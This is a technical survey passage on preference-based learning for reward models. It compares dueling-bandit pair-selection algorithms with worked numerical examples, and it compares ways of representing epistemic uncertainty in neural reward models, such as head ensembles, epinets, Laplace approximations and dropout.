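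With a few dozen features and thousands of comparisons, a full refit is fast and its error is small, so there is little reason to use the other methods. They become useful when there are too many features or comparisons for this to hold, or when the posterior is far from normal. In the table below, t is the number of comparisons so far, d the number of features, n the number of distinct options and k the number of sweeps or steps per update.

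| Method | Cost per update | Memory | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refit with Laplace approximation | td² + d³ per Newton step | td + d² | Misses skew after lopsided results |
| One-pass Laplace, diagonal only | d per optimization step | d | Overconfident about directions it has never compared |
| Pólya-Gamma Gibbs sampling | k(td² + d³) | td + d² | No simple test of whether k is large enough |
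| Langevin sampling | ktd | td | Large steps distort the variance, small steps move too slowly |
| Gaussian process with Laplace or expectation propagation | n³ per iteration | n² | Too slow for long lists, and expectation propagation may not converge |
| One-pass mirror descent | d² | d² | Keeps outdated slopes, so its variance can be too small |

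## Choosing pairs when options share a reward function

When options share a reward function, the learner can use the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ to compute the standard deviation s(z) of any reward difference. The rules for choosing a pair differ mainly in how they use s(z).

### Only the uncertainty of a difference matters

Suppose H⁻¹ has 0.01 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the data determine the first weight well and the second poorly. The estimated weights are (1, 0.2). Options 1, 2 and 3 have features (1, 0), (0.9, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), so their estimated rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.92. Option 1 is the leader, and the learner needs a challenger.

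Judged by its own uncertainty, option 2 looks like a possible winner. Its reward has a standard deviation of 0.09, so two standard deviations above the estimate is 1.08, higher than the leader's estimate. But option 2's reward is always 0.9 times option 1's, because both depend only on the first weight. Option 2 can be better only if that weight is negative, which is ten standard deviations below its estimate. The differences show this directly:

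| Challenger | Estimated lead over option 1 | Standard deviation | Lead plus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 2 | −0.10 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| Option 3 | −0.08 | 0.30 | +0.52 |

Option 3's feature difference is (−0.2, 0.6), and its variance is 0.04 × 0.01 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.0904. An optimistic learner therefore picks option 3. Each comparison of options 1 and 3 adds about 0.25 to 1/s(z)², which starts at 11. If the estimated lead stayed at −0.08, the learner would rule out option 3 after about 2,500 comparisons.

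### Optimistic rules

Saha and Gopalan (2020) proposed Maximum-Informative-Pair (MaxInP) in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, though later papers usually credit it to a 2021 publication by Saha. The algorithm starts by choosing random pairs, and each round after that has four steps.

1. Fit the weights θ̂ to all past comparisons, and compute V = Σzzᵀ, which leaves out the slopes that H contains.
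2. For every ordered pair of options x and y, compute the optimistic lead θ̂ᵀ(x − y) + η × width, where the width is √((x − y)ᵀV⁻¹(x − y)) and η is a constant.
3. Keep as plausible winners the options whose optimistic lead over every other option is above zero.
4. Show the two plausible winners with the largest width between them.

If the confidence bounds hold, the best option is among the plausible winners, and any other plausible winner falls short of it by at most 2η times the width between them. The chosen pair has the largest width, so each of its options falls short of the best by at most 2η times that pair's width. Saha and Gopalan show that the widths of the chosen pairs add up to about √(dT) over T rounds with d features. Since η grows with √d, the total regret grows with d√T.

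MaxInP can leave out option 1, the current leader, as it does when we add a fourth option with features (0.8, −0.6). For simplicity, we replace η times the width with two standard deviations, computed from H⁻¹. Option 4's estimated reward is only 0.68, but its optimistic lead over option 1 is −0.32 + 0.60 = 0.28, so it remains a plausible winner. The features of options 3 and 4 differ by (0, 1.2), and their estimated reward difference has a standard deviation of 0.60, twice that for options 1 and 3. MaxInP therefore shows options 3 and 4. By the current estimates, this adds 0.20 to the regret, compared with 0.04 for options 1 and 3.

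CoLSTIM, from Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, chooses a leader with some randomness and then looks for its toughest opponent. It also begins with random pairs, and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the weights, and draw a random number for each option from the distribution that describes the raters' noise. For the Bradley-Terry model this is the Gumbel distribution. Limit very large and very small draws.
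2. Multiply each draw by the width of the option's own reward, and add the result to its estimated reward. The option with the highest total is the leader.
3. Choose as challenger the option with the highest optimistic lead over the leader.

The name stands for "CoLST imitator", because step 2 imitates a rater. If each option's reward receives independent Gumbel noise, the chance that one option's total exceeds another's is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. In some rounds, and more often as time passes, all options share the same noise draw.

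In the example, a draw of 0.5 for option 3 and zero for the others makes option 3 the leader, with a value of 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.31 = 1.08, and option 4 its challenger. If all draws are zero, option 1 leads and option 3 challenges it. Because step 2 uses the uncertainty of single rewards, adding the same vector to every option's features can change which option leads, even though it changes no preference. Step 3 avoids this weakness. The effect is limited, since the regret bound of Bengs and colleagues allows arbitrarily small perturbations. The leader is then the option with the best estimate, and the learner explores only through the challenger.

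A third approach scores both options together. MaxPairUCB, which Li and colleagues attribute to Di and colleagues (2023), picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus β times the width between the two options. With width measured in standard deviations and β = 2, options 3 and 4 score 1.60 + 1.20 = 2.80, ahead of options 1 and 3 at 2.52. With β = 1, options 1 and 3 lead by 2.22 to 2.20. When β is below about 0.27, the learner compares option 1 with itself.

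VACDB, also by Di and colleagues, applies this score in layers and drops options as their estimates become more precise. Its regret bound is variance-aware, replacing √T with the square root of the summed variances of the answers. Lopsided comparisons add little to this sum because their answers have low variance. Under Bradley-Terry, however, a successful learner ends up comparing nearly equal options, whose answers have almost the largest possible variance. The bound therefore helps most when many rounds involve lopsided pairs, and those rounds also add the most regret.

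### Regret in features and rounds

GINOP, from *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026), also chooses the pair that maximizes estimated reward plus uncertainty. It takes the uncertainty from a confidence set based on the loss, and it works for general reward functions. For linear rewards, the bounds compare as follows, omitting constants and logarithms of T, where K is the number of options per round and κ is the curvature constant.

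| Rule | Pair shown | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| MaxInP | Most uncertain pair of plausible winners | κd√T |
| CoLSTIM | Perturbed leader and its most optimistic challenger | κd√T |
| Sta'D | Any pair too uncertain for the current stage | κ√(dT log K) |
| VACDB | Best combined score within a layer | κd√(sum of variances) + κ²d |
| GINOP | Best combined score over all pairs | d√T + κd³ |

Sta'D (Stagewise-Adaptive-Duel) is Saha and Gopalan's other algorithm. Each round goes through stages with tolerances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If some pair's confidence width exceeds the current tolerance, the learner shows that pair and stores the answer with that stage. Otherwise, it drops every option whose estimated reward is lower than another's by more than the tolerance, and moves to the next stage. Once all widths are below 1/√T, it compares the option with the highest estimated reward against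 the one that could plausibly beat it by the most.

Each stage uses only its own data, which keeps the answers statistically independent and removes a factor of about √d from the confidence widths. If a learner chooses among five answers with 4,096 features, √(d log K) is 81, about a fiftieth of d. But the proof requires an initial phase of random pairs. Even with ten features, the formula for its length gives more than two million rounds, while the paper's experiments lasted about 1,500.

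Saha and Gopalan proved a worst-case lower bound of √(dT) on regret, while Li and colleagues proved one of d√T. The results are compatible because they describe different sets of options. Li and colleagues let the options fill a ball in d dimensions. Covering that ball takes a number of options, K, that is exponential in d, so log K is about d and √(dT log K) also becomes d√T.

Bengs and colleagues found that the √(dT) lower bound applies even to weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options shown. This is consistent with the constant bound for a fixed list of options, because that constant depends on the margins between the options, while the lower bound applies to the hardest problem for each learner, where margins can be arbitrarily small.

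GINOP's bound has no κ in the term that grows with T, because that term depends on the logistic slope only for a pair of equally good options. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from observed rewards, but this holds only for long runs. With ten features and reward differences of up to 10, κ is about 22,000, and the term κd³ exceeds d√T until more than a trillion rounds have passed.

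The experiments rank the algorithms less consistently than the bounds do. Saha and Gopalan simulated 50 options with ten features and found that MaxInP and Sta'D had lower regret than RUCB and self-sparring, which ignore features. With the same numbers of options and features, Bengs and colleagues found MaxInP only slightly better than choosing at random, and CoLSTIM clearly better than both. Saha and Gopalan did not report their η, so Bengs and colleagues set it to √(d log T). This may explain the difference, because a large η excludes few options, and MaxInP then shows the most uncertain pair even if both options are poor.

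CoLSTIM was also much faster, taking about 7 seconds per run to choose pairs, compared with 155 to 165 for MaxInP, which has to consider up to 1,225 pairs in each round. CoLSTIM still had the lowest regret when its perturbations were normally distributed and the simulated raters' noise followed a Gumbel distribution, so the two distributions don't seem to need to match exactly.

### Feel-Good Thompson Sampling

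Posterior sampling does not need a formula for each pair's width. FGTS.CDB, the algorithm in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, has three steps per round.

1. Draw two weight vectors, θ¹ and θ², independently, each from its own posterior.
2. Choose the best available option under θ¹ as option a¹, and the best under θ² as option a².
3. Show the pair, and add the answer to the data for both posteriors.

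Each posterior contains an extra term. For every past round, the logarithm of the probability of θ¹ changes by

−η × (logistic loss) + μ × [max r_θ(a) − r_θ(a²)],

where the maximum runs over the available options and a² is the opponent shown in that round. The posterior for θ² uses a¹ as the opponent. The μ term is the *feel-good* term, and it favours models in which some available option is much better than the opponent.

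The feel-good term takes effect slowly. The theorem sets η to 0.25 and the term's coefficient, μ, to 1/(10e^B√T), where B is the maximum length of the weight vector and T is the number of rounds. For B = 1 and 2,500 rounds, μ is about 0.0007. Suppose two models fit 1,000 past answers equally well, but the first rates the best option 1.5 above the opponent on average and the second rates it only 0.5 above. With this μ, the feel-good term makes the first model about twice as probable as the second.

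To see why the proof needs the term, let r* be the true reward and a* the best option. The shortfall of a¹ is r*(a*) − r*(a¹). With θ = θ¹, it equals E − F, where

E = [r_θ(a¹) − r_θ(a²)] − [r*(a¹) − r*(a²)],

F = [r_θ(a¹) − r_θ(a²)] − [r*(a*) − r*(a²)].

E is the model's error in the reward gap between the two options shown, and F is the amount by which it overestimates the largest lead any option has over the opponent. Suppose the true rewards of a*, a¹ and a² are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.5, but the sampled model gives them 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. With a² as the opponent, the learner shows a¹. E is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, F is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the shortfall is E − F = 0.4. Repeating the comparison of a¹ and a² would correct the error of 0.1. It might never correct the other 0.3, which comes from underrating a*, an option the learner did not show.

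This problem disappears on average if the true weights are drawn from the learner's prior. The true weights and an ordinary posterior sample then have the same distribution given the data, so F averages zero. F need not average zero for one fixed set of true weights, and Zhang showed in 2022 that the worst-case regret of ordinary linear Thompson sampling is larger than necessary. He added a feel-good term for bandits with observed rewards, based only on the best option's reward. In a duel, the proof for that version would be left with an error in the opponent's absolute reward, which can't be learned from comparisons. Li and colleagues remove this error by subtracting the opponent's reward in the feel-good term. Their proof also relies on drawing θ¹ and θ² independently, so that it can average over the model and the opponent separately.

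The resulting bound on expected regret is d√T up to logarithmic factors, which matches their lower bound. The constant in the explicit version includes 10e^B. With ten features, rewards between −1 and 1, and a uniform prior over the weights, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 4.5 million rounds.

The experiments were far shorter, with 2,500 rounds and 32 options whose 5, 10 or 15 features were each −1 or 1. Li and colleagues tuned the confidence widths or perturbations of MaxInP, MaxPairUCB and CoLSTIM over four values from 0.01 to 10. FGTS.CDB had much lower regret than all of them, and its regret varied least between runs. It also performed well with μ set to zero, so the experiments support posterior sampling with two independent draws but do not show that the feel-good term helped. In later tests by Ben Yahmed and colleagues, with 30 options, ten features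 and 2,000 rounds, GINOP had lower regret than FGTS.CDB.

Li and colleagues stress that their method suits very large sets of options, since it only has to find the best option under each sample. But drawing the sample also takes computation, because the feel-good term requires finding the best option in every past round under the current weights. By round 2,500, a single Langevin step over all the data evaluates about 80,000 options.

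### Regret per unit of information

*Information-directed sampling* weighs the regret of a comparison directly against what the learner would gain from it. For each pair, the learner computes

(expected regret)² / (expected information gained),

and shows the pair with the smallest ratio. A fuller version can also randomize between pairs. Information is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, about which option is best or about the weights.

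In the four-option example, the expected reward of whichever option turns out to be best is about 1.11, given the normal posterior. Measuring information about the weights in nats (units based on the natural logarithm) gives these values:

| Pair | Expected regret | Information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 with itself | 0.11 | 0 | infinite |
| Options 1 and 3 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 2.0 |
| Options 3 and 4 | 0.31 | 0.039 | 2.4 |

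Comparing options 3 and 4 gives about 3.6 times as much information as comparing options 1 and 3, but its squared regret is 4.4 times as large, so the learner shows options 1 and 3. A rule that maximizes only information, such as infomax, would choose options 3 and 4.

The regret is squared because this leads to a simple bound. Suppose the ratio never exceeds Γ. The regret of a round is then at most √(Γ × information). The information about the best option over all rounds cannot exceed the initial entropy, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the total regret after N rounds is at most

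√(Γ × N × initial entropy).

With 50 equally likely winners, the entropy is ln 50, or 3.9. If Γ is 2, the regret after 1,000 rounds is at most 88. The bound applies to any method that keeps the ratio small, even if the method never computes the ratio. Novoseller and colleagues use the ratio to analyse posterior sampling. Using it to choose pairs takes more computation, because the learner has to estimate the expected information for every pair.

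### Comparing sequences of actions

Novoseller and colleagues study raters who compare two *trajectories*, or sequences of states and actions. A driver might prefer one journey to another without saying which turn made it better. Working out which steps explain the preference is the *credit assignment* problem. The learner also has to learn how actions change the state.

Their algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, repeats these steps:

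1. Draw one set of transition probabilities and one set of rewards for all state-action pairs from the posterior.
2. Compute the best policy for that draw by value iteration, which works backwards from the last step.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with new draws to get another policy.
4. Run both policies, ask which trajectory the rater prefers, and update the posteriors.

Unlike an ordinary duel, a comparison of a policy with itself can be informative, because chance may produce two different trajectories.

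For credit assignment, the learner describes each trajectory by the number of times it visits each state-action pair, and assumes that the trajectory's total reward is the sum over those visits. In the main version, it fits the rewards by Bayesian linear regression. Let x be the visit counts of the preferred trajectory minus those of the other. The estimated rewards are

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ ½x, where M = λI + Σxxᵀ.

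Suppose there are three state-action pairs, A, B and C, and λ = 1. One trajectory visits A twice and B once, another visits A twice and C once, and the rater prefers the one with B. Then x = (0, 1, −1), and the estimated rewards are 0 for A, 0.17 for B and −0.17 for C. A's estimate is 0 because both trajectories visit it equally often, so the preference is attributed equally to B and C. Next, the rater prefers three visits to A over two visits to A and one to C. The estimates become 0.125 for A, 0.125 for B and −0.25 for C. C has the lowest estimate because both rejected trajectories visit it.

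The regret bound grows like S√(2AT log A), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the total number of steps. It holds only asymptotically, because the proof needs the estimated transition probabilities to converge. It also assumes that the probability of preferring a trajectory rises linearly with the reward difference. Novoseller and colleagues found that the usual proofs for linear bandits don't carry over to comparisons, so they used the information ratio instead.

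Dueling Posterior Sampling was tested in three types of simulated environment, with 100 runs each. In RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions, a small reward is easy to find and a larger one requires persistence. The second type was randomly generated, with ten states and five actions, and in the third a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The algorithm did much better than an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with a posterior-sampling learner that saw the numerical rewards. Gaussian-process models of the rewards often performed best, although the regret bound does not cover them. In RiverSwim, slightly noisy preferences usually led to better results than nearly noiseless ones, because the latter made it harder for the learner to abandon the small reward.

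*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) replaces the table of rewards with a general class of functions, each of which predicts the total future reward of taking an action in a given state. In each round, the learner draws one function from the posterior, follows the best policy under it, and compares the resulting trajectory with one from the previous round's policy. This requires only one new draw per round, and the comparison policy improves along with the learner.

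Their regret bound grows with √T and with the square root of the *Bellman eluder dimension*. This dimension is roughly the length of the longest sequence of situations in which no situation's outcome can be predicted from the earlier ones. For a linear function, it is about the number of features.

The result is purely theoretical, and Feng and Fu acknowledge that computing the posterior is the bottleneck. They also require the class to contain every average of functions that the posterior might produce, and they leave open how much this enlarges familiar classes. Their bound is proportional to κ, which they give as 2 for the logistic function. But κ as they define it depends on the range of trajectory rewards. For ten-step episodes with up to one unit of reward per step, κ is about 22,000, so the bound is far weaker than it would be with κ = 2.

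### Nonlinear rewards

*Preferential Bayesian optimization* uses a Gaussian-process preference model to search a large or continuous set of options, such as the settings of a machine. After each answer, the learner updates the model and picks the next pair by a rule that balances high estimated rewards against uncertainty. Ben Yahmed and colleagues summarize three recent rules whose regret bounds depend on γ, the most information that T comparisons could give about the reward function.

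POP-BO keeps one option from the previous round and adds the option with the highest upper bound on its chance of winning. Its regret grows with (γT)^(3/4), which is smaller than T only after more than γ³ rounds. MaxMinLCB chooses the pair by treating the two options as players in a game, and has a regret bound of κ²γ√T. MR-LPF works in phases and removes κ from the bound. On a standard test function with many local peaks, GINOP and MR-LPF had similar regret over 2,000 rounds, and both had less than POP-BO and MaxMinLCB. This agrees with the theory, although one function with 30 options is limited evidence.

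*Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), by Verma and colleagues, uses a neural network to estimate the reward. The learner makes the option with the highest estimate the leader, then uses an upper confidence bound or a posterior draw to pick a challenger. With K options it considers only K − 1 pairs, which for 50 options means 49 instead of 1,225. The regret bound is κd̃√T, where d̃ is an effective number of features. It applies to extremely wide networks, whose output changes almost linearly with their parameters during training. The gradient of the output with respect to the parameters then acts as a fixed list of features, so the learner can compute the uncertainty of a reward difference much as in the linear case. Networks of ordinary width can change their features as they learn, and the bound does not cover the resulting uncertainty.

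## Representing uncertainty in neural reward models

A neural reward model usually has two parts. The *backbone* is a pretrained language model that turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The *head* is a small network that turns the embedding into a reward. Training can change both parts, so the learner's uncertainty is no longer limited to the weights on a fixed list of features. The learner also can't compute a Hessian for the whole model, because with nine billion parameters the matrix would have about 8 × 10^19 entries.

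### What a single network leaves out

A single reward model predicts a probability of one half both when raters have split evenly over many similar pairs and when its training data contains nothing like either answer. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing to which a network assigns equal probabilities of being a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about the drawing, or the network may need more data.

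Some methods treat a small difference in reward as a sign of uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, points out that this captures uncertainty about the preference but not about the reward. A learner that always asked about the pair with the smallest difference in reward would waste questions on evenly matched answers. It would also miss cases where the network gives an unfamiliar answer a very high or low reward by extrapolating from unrelated ones. To find these cases, the learner needs several plausible reward functions so it can see where they differ.

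### Training an ensemble of heads

An ensemble provides these functions, but training and storing many complete language models takes a lot of compute and disk space. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates that ten separate reward models based on Google's Gemma 2B take up about 90 gigabytes, compared with 9.34 for one shared backbone with ten heads. Sharing the backbone also saves time, because the backbone processes each answer only once and every head uses the resulting embedding.

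1. Take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and use the output of the last remaining layer as the embedding.
2. Attach several heads, each with its own random starting weights.
3. Either penalize each head for moving away from its starting weights, or pair it with a second random network that never changes and add the two outputs.
4. For each comparison, compute every head's reward for both answers and apply the logistic loss to each head separately.
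5. Update the heads, leaving the backbone and the fixed networks as they are.
6. For a new pair of answers, compute the reward difference under each head. The mean is the estimate, and the spread represents epistemic uncertainty.

Applying the loss to each head separately makes each one a plausible reward function. If the learner trained only the average prediction, one head could be badly wrong as long as another head's errors offset its own.

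As with linear rewards, only the uncertainty of the difference between the two answers' rewards matters in step 6. If one head gives answers A and B rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them −3 and −4, the heads' rewards for A differ by 5, but both heads put A ahead by 1. *RewardUQ* measures the spread of each answer's reward separately, so it needs an extra penalty that keeps each head's rewards centred on zero.

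### What keeps the heads apart

Random initialization alone may not be enough to make the heads of an ensemble differ. The ten heads in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* have 2,048 trainable parameters each (20,480 in total), which suggests that each head is a weighted sum of the embedding. If so, with a frozen backbone, the logistic loss has no separate local minima, and heads trained for long enough on the same comparisons agree about everything those comparisons determine. Heads with hidden layers can converge to different solutions, but they are not guaranteed to.

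Penalizing each head for moving away from its own starting weights gives each head a different target. In the simplest case, the only unknown is the reward difference D between two answers. Suppose three heads start at −1, 0 and 1, each with a penalty of ½(D − start)². With no data they stay there, and their standard deviation is 1. After four comparisons, with two wins for each answer, they move to −0.51, 0 and 0.51. Comparisons of unrelated answers would not have moved them, so the heads still disagree where data are missing.

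However, the penalty makes the heads agree too quickly where data are plentiful. After 400 comparisons that split evenly, the heads are at −0.01, 0 and 0.01. Their standard deviation is 0.01, whereas the posterior under a standard normal prior has a standard deviation of 0.10. All three heads were trained on the same 200 wins and 200 losses, although raters could easily have produced 210 wins and 190 losses. The *bootstrap* adds this variation by training each head on its own random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. In this example, resampling raises the standard deviation of a large ensemble to 0.10.

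*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves an exact version of this result for linear models with normally distributed noise. To get one posterior sample, the learner draws weights from the prior, adds fresh noise to the data, and fits the noisy data with a penalty for moving away from the drawn weights. An ensemble without noisy or resampled data therefore omits part of the uncertainty. Osband and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that resampling helps when labels are noisy and the amount of noise varies. Preference labels are noisy, unlike most image labels.

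The fixed networks in step 3 are *randomized prior functions*. Suppose the data show that A is ahead of B by 0.3, while one head's fixed network puts A ahead by 0.8 and another's puts A behind by 0.6. The trainable parts learn to add −0.5 and 0.9, so both totals are 0.3. For an unfamiliar pair, the fixed networks might give −0.7 and 0.4. The trainable parts have not learned to cancel these values, so the heads disagree by about 1.1. If the new pair resembles the old one, some of the earlier correction still applies and the disagreement is smaller.

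For linear models, the penalty and the fixed network give the same posterior samples. With neural networks, Osband and colleagues (2018) found that fixed networks did significantly better than the penalty in reinforcement learning. They suggest the reason is that a network has a huge number of weights but a much smaller output, so it makes sense to express prior beliefs through the output. A fixed network also lets the designer choose starting weights that train well without treating them as prior beliefs. For reward models, the best setting for an ensemble of heads in *RewardUQ* omitted the penalty for two of the ten base models.

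### Epistemic neural networks and epinets

An *epistemic neural network* gives all these methods a common form. It takes the prompt x, the answer a, and a random input z, called the *epistemic index*, and outputs r(x,a,z). Each value of z selects one complete reward function, so the learner must use the same z for every answer it compares. A reference distribution specifies how often each value of z occurs.

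In an ensemble of ten heads, z selects a head and is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. A conventional reward model is the special case of an epistemic neural network in which changing z has no effect. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for collecting preference data, uses an epistemic neural network as its reward model.

An *epinet*, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces separate heads with one small network that takes z as an input. Here z is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. For a reward model, the output would be

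r(x,a,z) = base(x,a) + M(φ,z)ᵀz + prior(φ,z),

where φ is the embedding, M is a trainable network that produces one number for each entry of z, and the prior is a fixed random network. Training uses the ordinary loss with sampled values of z. It treats φ as a constant in the epinet, so errors in the epinet do not change the backbone.

Suppose the base puts A ahead of B by 0.3, and the other two terms together add 0.4z₁ − 0.3z₂ to that difference. Then A is ahead by 0.4 when z = (1, 1), and B is ahead by 0.4 when z = (−1, 1). Across all draws, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, and B is ahead about 27% of the time. The learner can draw thousands of these reward functions after running the backbone only once on each answer.

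Osband and colleagues proved that an epinet approaches the exact posterior as the number of entries in z grows, but the proof requires a linear model, normal noise and randomly perturbed training data. They also tested an epinet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using a frozen image classifier, 30 entries in z and a trainable network with a single layer of 50 hidden units. It predicted groups of labels better than an ensemble of 100 complete classifiers, and used fewer parameters in total than two of those classifiers. However, predicting photograph labels doesn't show how well an epinet would represent uncertainty about human preferences.

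### Ten heads in 2024 and a hundred in 2026

Google DeepMind has published two reward-model designs of this type. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used a small ensemble on a frozen language-model backbone. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger ensemble and also trained the backbone.

| | 2024 design | 2026 design |
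|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Gemini Nano, frozen throughout | Gemma 9B, trained together with the point-estimate head |
| Point-estimate head | None in the ensemble model | Two hidden layers of 1,024 units |
| Trainable ensemble networks | 10, with two hidden layers of 128 units | 100, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units |
| Fixed prior networks | None | 100, with two hidden layers of 256 units |
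| What keeps the heads apart | Random starts and a penalty for leaving them | Random starts and the fixed prior networks |

In the 2024 design, the penalty's weight is inversely proportional to the total number of comparisons, so the starting weights act as a fixed amount of evidence that the data gradually outweigh. Dwaracherla and colleagues also tuned a scale factor that controls how much the heads vary, trying 0.1, 1 and 10 and keeping whichever performed best. The size of the disagreement is therefore partly a design choice, and a standard deviation of 0.5 across heads need not represent the same uncertainty as it would in an exact posterior.

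The 2026 model uses an index from 0 to 100. Zero selects the point-estimate head. Any other value selects one fixed network and one trainable network, and the model adds their outputs. After each batch of 64 comparisons, the model is trained in two stages.

1. Update the backbone and the point-estimate head with the ordinary logistic loss, leaving the ensemble unchanged.
2. Freeze the backbone and update each of the 100 trainable networks with its own logistic loss. The fixed networks never change.

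This lets the embedding adapt to preferences without training the backbone on a hundred extra losses. But when the backbone changes, the fixed networks receive different embeddings, so their outputs change even though their weights don't. The trainable networks then have to correct for these changes as well as learn from new answers.

Asghari and colleagues report that the extra networks add well under 5% to the model's nine billion parameters. At the stated widths, however, the networks would add about 570 million parameters, or 6%, if each took the full 3,584-dimensional embedding of the public Gemma 2 9B model as input.

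More heads give a steadier estimate of disagreement. If heads were independent draws from a normal distribution, the estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 24% with ten heads and 7% with a hundred. If an answer has a 5% chance of being the best, the probability that no head ranks it first falls from 60% with ten heads to 0.6% with a hundred. Dwaracherla and colleagues nevertheless found that performance under double Thompson sampling levelled off at about ten heads. The 2026 experiments do not show how much the extra heads helped, because they introduced the ensemble together with a new rule for choosing pairs.

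### Laplace approximations, dropout and hypermodels

*Last-layer Laplace* needs only one head. It applies the Laplace approximation for linear rewards, using the embedding as the features, so it leaves out all uncertainty about the embedding. With 4,096 features, the Hessian takes 67 megabytes at four bytes per entry, which makes this one of the least computationally demanding methods.

*RewardUQ* leaves the logistic slopes out of the Hessian to avoid recomputing every term when the weights change. Since a slope is never more than 0.25, each comparison then counts at least four times as much as it should. Where the data outweigh the penalty, the standard deviation is at most half its proper size. Widening all the intervals by the same factor can correct part of this error, but not the larger error for lopsided comparisons.

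*RewardUQ* compared the Laplace method with three others: an ensemble of 20 heads, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, and dropout with 20 random masks. A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, is a set of small trainable matrices that modify a language model's frozen weights, so the members of an adapter ensemble can differ in how they represent an answer as well as in how they score it. This takes more computation, so the tests of adapters and dropout stopped at models with four billion parameters, while those of the head ensemble and the Laplace method went up to 32 billion.

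The researchers trained the models on three preference datasets, with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and tested them on the public benchmark RewardBench. They used a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. Last-layer Laplace had the highest score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of heads when trained on UltraFeedback.

The choice of backbone mattered more than the choice of method. Last-layer Laplace and the ensemble of heads rely on a fixed embedding, and both did much better with a backbone trained on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose backbone, they did worse than adapters and dropout. An engineer with a good existing reward model therefore has little reason to use an ensemble of adapters.

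However, these rankings are less informative about choosing pairs. *RewardUQ* counts a prediction as confident only if the separate reward intervals for the two answers don't overlap, so it can class a pair as uncertain even when every head predicts the same difference in reward.

*Laplace on low-rank adapters* keeps one set of adapters and estimates how far their weights could plausibly move. It approximates the reward as a linear function of small changes in those weights. The variance of a reward difference is then gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of that difference with respect to the adapter weights and H is the Hessian. This variance includes some uncertainty about the embedding. However, a rank-16 adapter on a single 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has 131,072 parameters, so its full Hessian has about 17 billion entries. Practical versions have to approximate H, for example by treating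 blocks of weights as independent. *RewardUQ* cites a 2024 paper by Adam Yang and colleagues that applied this method to reward models, but did not include it in the comparison. The comparison therefore provides no direct evidence that it beats the much simpler last-layer version.

*Dropout* randomly switches off some of a network's units. If it is left on after training, each random mask gives a different prediction, and the mask acts as the epistemic index. The only extra computation is rerunning the part of the network that contains the dropout. In *RewardUQ*, that part is just the final layer of a language model trained directly on preferences, and an answer's reward is the change in its log-probability.

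The spread of dropout predictions need not shrink as data accumulate. Osband and colleagues (2018) proved that duplicating an entire dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Suppose a model has a single weight, A wins 75% of comparisons with B, and dropout sets the reward difference to zero in 10% of passes. The weight that minimizes the average loss is 1.10 and the standard deviation across masks is 0.33, whether there are four comparisons or 4,000. With a standard normal prior, the standard deviation from a Laplace approximation falls from 0.72 after four comparisons to 0.04 after 4,000. Dropout's reasonable results in *RewardUQ* come from training on fixed datasets, so they don't show that a learner can use dropout to decide when to stop asking about a pair.

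A *hypermodel* is a network that takes the index z as input and produces the weights of another network. The simplest version adds a weighted sum of fixed directions to a central set of weights. For a head with 280,000 weights and an index of ten numbers, this adds 2.8 million parameters to learn, about as many as ten separate heads have. The learner can then draw any number of different heads. Osband and colleagues included a hypermodel in tests on artificial classification problems in 2021. After tuning, all the methods predicted single labels about equally well, but the epinet gave better joint predictions with less computation. This favors the epinet, though none of these works tested a hypermodel as a reward model.

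### Testing with joint predictions

Researchers usually test a reward model on how well it predicts one held-out answer at a time. Testing these *marginal* predictions cannot show whether the model represents its own uncertainty. Suppose one coin is fair and another always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. The probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other, whose second toss always matches its first.

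A *joint* prediction assigns a probability to several results together. To compute one with an epistemic neural network, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the results under each value of z, then averages the products. Suppose half the heads of an ensemble give A a probability of 0.9 of beating B, and half give it 0.1. The marginal prediction is 0.5, but the probability that A wins twice is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. A single network that predicts 0.5 would give 0.25. The difference of 0.16 is the variance of the win probability across heads, which is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. After one win for A, the ensemble would raise its prediction for the next comparison to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, while the single network would still predict 0.5 without retraining.

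The test uses the *joint log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to all the observed results together. Osband and colleagues proved that a model can have a small marginal loss and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. But a small enough joint loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions in any problem whose payoff depends on those results.

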